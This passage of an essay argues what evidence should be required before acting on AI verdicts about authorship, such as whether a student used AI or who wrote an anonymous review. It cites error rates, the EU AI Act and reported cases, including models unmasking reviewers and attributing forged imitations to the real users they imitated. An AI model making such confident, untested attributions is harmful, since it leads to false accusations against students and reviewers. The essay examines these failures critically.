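Someone also has to argue that the case resembles the tests in language, length, genre and the help the writer had. A model's explanation is sometimes a sign that its verdict is unreliable. Opus 5.5's accuracy on AI prose with human ideas fell from 80% to 35% when it argued that a date in the text showed the text was older than language models. A teacher who sees that argument for a verdict of "human" should give the verdict little weight.

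At least one evaluation should come from people who neither make nor sell the system. Desai and colleagues, for example, cite one by the evaluation company Vals AI, which reported in September 2026 that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors at identifying machine-written prose.

The person judged should be able to see the record, including the question, the full answer, the model version and the test results. She may know things that nobody else does, such as that she dictated the essay or that the opening paragraph came from her tutor's template, but she can't raise them if she doesn't know about the test.

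### How much evidence for which use

Asking for all eight every time would be absurd. The requirement should grow with the harm that a mistake could do.

| Use of the verdict | What to require |
|---|---|
| Curiosity that affects nobody | Nothing |
| Deciding whether to look further | An exact question, a "cannot tell" option, a small test and a record |
| Discipline, such as a failed course or a dismissal | All eight, plus evidence from outside the text |
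| Prosecution | All eight, plus several independent studies and a preserved system that the defence can run itself |

The second row is the hardest to enforce because people tend to treat a lead as a conclusion, as Detroit police did with Robert Williams.

The lower the false positive rate a decision requires, the larger the test should be. If a detector flags none of n human-written texts, the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate is about 3/n. A bound of 10% therefore requires about 30 texts, 1% requires 300 and 0.1% requires 3,000. A teacher could find 30 old essays in an afternoon, but few schools could collect 3,000 of known origin.

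A second kind of evidence can do as much as a far better detector, provided the person judging it doesn't know the detector's score. Suppose AI wrote 5% of the essays in a course, and a detector catches 97% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A flagged essay then has about an 84% chance of being AI-written, which is too low to justify a penalty. Suppose a lecturer then asks the student to explain her essay, and students who used AI are 20 times as likely to fail this test as students who didn't. If she fails, the chance rises to about 99%. The figure of 20 is invented, and the real one could be much smaller, because nervous students may fail to explain essays they wrote themselves.

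### Two requests

The table applies the eight requirements to Fable 5.2 naming a reviewer and to Gemini 4 Carbon checking a student's essay for AI prose. The results come from Desai and colleagues.

| Requirement | "Name this anonymous reviewer" | "Did this student use AI?" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question and population | Met for machine-learning reviewers | Partly met, since the tests count even light AI editing as AI prose |
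| Tests with an upper bound | Met, but nearly half the answers are wrong | Met for older English texts, with a bound of about 0.05% |
| Repeatability | Weak, since only a third of Reddit comments got the same name in all five runs | Good, since changing the dates changed at most four of 190 verdicts |
| Fixed version and retesting | Up to the user | Up to the user |
| Abstention | Poor, since it named someone for 93% of texts | Partly met, since it can report a mixture |
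| Resemblance to the tests | Depends on who the reviewer is | Mostly checkable from the essay and the course |
| Independent evaluation | Not for the confidential reviews | Partly met, since Vals AI's result is for other models |
| Record open to the person judged | Only if someone keeps one | Only if the university keeps one |

A list of suspects helps with the first request. The researchers gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on the conference's public reviewer list and told it to choose from them. On 2,000 reviews, its accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the right name was missing for about 16% of the reviews, and any name the model chose for those was wrong. It picked the right name about nine times in ten when that name was on the list, but an angry author working from the same list could not know whether his reviewer was on it.

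These mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. Lee cites a 2025 audit by Wyss and Overdorf, who found that when the true author was not among the candidates, the system tended to choose someone from the true author's demographic group. In a field with few women, the same few could repeatedly come under suspicion.

Forgery is another danger. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and the name of a forum, and asked it to write two comments in that user's style. They then asked the same model who had written each comment. For 74 of the 166 accounts that it knew well and had identified from real comments, the model attributed at least one imitation to the imitated user.

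Even if the first request met all eight requirements, most people would have no good reason to make it, because a correct answer would also do harm. A conference investigating threats in a review might have one, but it already has the reviewer's name in its records.

Much better evidence is possible for the second request. A university could run Carbon on 300 essays that students wrote this year under supervision, with whatever help its rules allow. If Carbon flagged none of them, the university would have better evidence than courts had for most forensic techniques in the twentieth century. A flag would then be a good reason to ask for drafts, and could support a penalty if other evidence supported it and the student had broken a clear rule. A teacher who pastes one essay into the chatbot on her phone doesn't have this evidence, even if the chatbot is Carbon.

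### What developers' rules say about uncertainty

Developers' published rules for how their models should behave cover uncertainty in general terms. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its 2025 versions, ranks the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also says the model should mention its uncertainty when this would affect what the user does, particularly when the stakes are high. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, asks the model to acknowledge when it doesn't know something and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

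OpenAI's ranking puts a wrong answer below no answer, unlike right-or-wrong grading, which rewards guessing. But the ranking is only an aim, and GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the worst-ranked outcome when it assessed a chapter it had never read. The rules also depend on the model's ability to recognize the limits of its knowledge, which was poor in Lee's study of age. Neither document gives an error rate for any judgment, so users can learn from them what the developer wants but not how often the model is right.

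Fable 5.2's refusals show the limits of such rules. Of the 162 written replies in which it declined to name an author, only 50 mentioned privacy or the risk of a wrong attribution. It more often cited a lack of evidence, which is a good reason to decline but does not protect a reviewer whom the model recognises.

### What the EU AI Act requires

European law is more specific, at least for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers to design these systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers must also state the accuracy level and how they measured it in the instructions for use. A school or police force would then have figures to compare with its own cases.

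The EU AI Act sets no minimum level of accuracy. Recital 74 ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the state of the art, so a lie detector could be as good as any on the market and still be too inaccurate to use. The European Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) connects the Act's legal terms with machine learning research to support this work.

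These accuracy rules do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act to delay them, explains that late technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

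The evidence required depends largely on which uses count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* guidance includes AI that helps police detect deepfakes in evidence, find forged signatures, assess a witness's credibility or read fleeting facial expressions during an interrogation. It excludes AI that compares marks on a bullet with a database to identify the weapon, which it classes as a file search. That seems a mistake, because an officer could easily treat the closest match as an identification, and even trained examiners make false matches.

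The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* guidance classifies software that watches for cheating during an exam as high-risk, but not software that checks homework for plagiarism against a database, partly because students do homework unsupervised. The guidance doesn't mention AI-text detectors. By the same reasoning, a detector that a teacher uses on homework would probably not be high-risk either, unless its scores feed into grades, since grading tools are high-risk. The consequences for a student, such as failing a course, may be similar in either case.

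One exemption from the high-risk rules covers a situation close to what happened at Texas A&M–Commerce. If a human supervisor already suspects a student during an online test and uses AI to confirm or dismiss the suspicion, the Commission counts the AI as improving on a completed human judgment, so those rules don't apply. But someone who already suspects a student is especially likely to accept the AI's confirmation without question.

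The scheme fits chatbots badly because it classifies systems mainly by intended purpose, and developers offer chatbots for almost everything. An organisation that turns a general system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendment, the original developer must then supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms of use may be enough to avoid these duties.

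Organisations that use any AI system, including a chatbot, have a weaker duty. They must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, with regard for the people they will use it on. The amendment softened this duty and does not require them to guarantee any specific level of understanding. A university could reasonably start by teaching its staff why a chatbot can't remember whether it wrote an essay.

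### Objections to the demand for tests

Human judgment is often untested too, so in some cases it makes sense to prefer a tested machine to an untested person. It seems unfair, for example, to reject a detector with one known error in 9,687 texts in favour of a teacher with no record at all. This is also a reason to test the teachers, which a school could do with the same essays. But it doesn't justify relying on an untested chatbot, whose error rate is also unknown. A flawed model also affects more people than a teacher with poor judgment, because its errors reach every school that uses it rather than one teacher's classes.

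Retesting is cheap, which partly answers another complaint, that developers release models faster than anyone can validate them. GPT-6.1 Sol cost Desai and colleagues about $27 per 1,000 documents, so a university could rerun 300 essays for roughly $8. Collecting texts of known origin takes longer, but the university can reuse them if it keeps them off the internet, where they might end up in training data. The complaint is stronger for questions such as whether someone is lying, where ground truth is expensive to establish, and for people who use a chat app, since the model behind it may change without their noticing. They can't assume that a newer model is safer, because some training that improves reasoning has made models worse at abstaining.

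Requiring this evidence would also block some useful tools. Some students who cheated will go unpunished because nobody has validated a detector for their subject. Researchers may never build a good test set for Welsh or Yoruba, so schools that teach in those languages would have to do without a detector. Large companies can pay for evaluations more easily than small ones. Requiring less evidence when the stakes are lower would avoid some of these problems, since a school needs very little evidence to ask for drafts. For penalties, the requirement still seems worthwhile despite the remaining problems, and anyone who disagrees should say how many false accusations they would accept.

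### Who should supply the evidence

The model should decline to answer when it has no basis for a judgment, but it is the worst candidate for deciding how much evidence a user needs before acting on one. It has no information about what the user will do with the judgment, and any estimate it gives of its own reliability is also untested.

Developers are much better placed to test AI judgments. They know when a version changes, and they can test a common question once for millions of users. They could publish error rates for the most requested judgments and train the model to cite those rates or decline. Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publication, and suggest that developers could make models refuse more often to name authors. But a developer doesn't know a particular school's students or rules, and it has a commercial interest in favorable results.

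Individual users know the case but rarely have the time or training to run a proper test. It is reasonable to expect a teacher to ask the AI a neutral question, keep the answer, and tell the student that she asked.

The institution that imposes the penalty should be mainly responsible for testing the detector, because it chooses whether to rely on the verdict and can collect texts from its own students or staff. Forensic examiners had little reason to measure their error rates while courts accepted their word, and detector companies are in a similar position with their customers. If universities refused to penalise anyone without published tests, the companies would have a strong reason to publish more. A small school could share a test set with others, or rely on drafts and a conversation with the student.

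The people who called Jamir Nazir's story machine-made on social media weren't acting for an institution, so no rule about evidence would have stopped them from posting a screenshot. But a magazine or prize committee can still refuse to act on the screenshot until someone supplies the required evidence.
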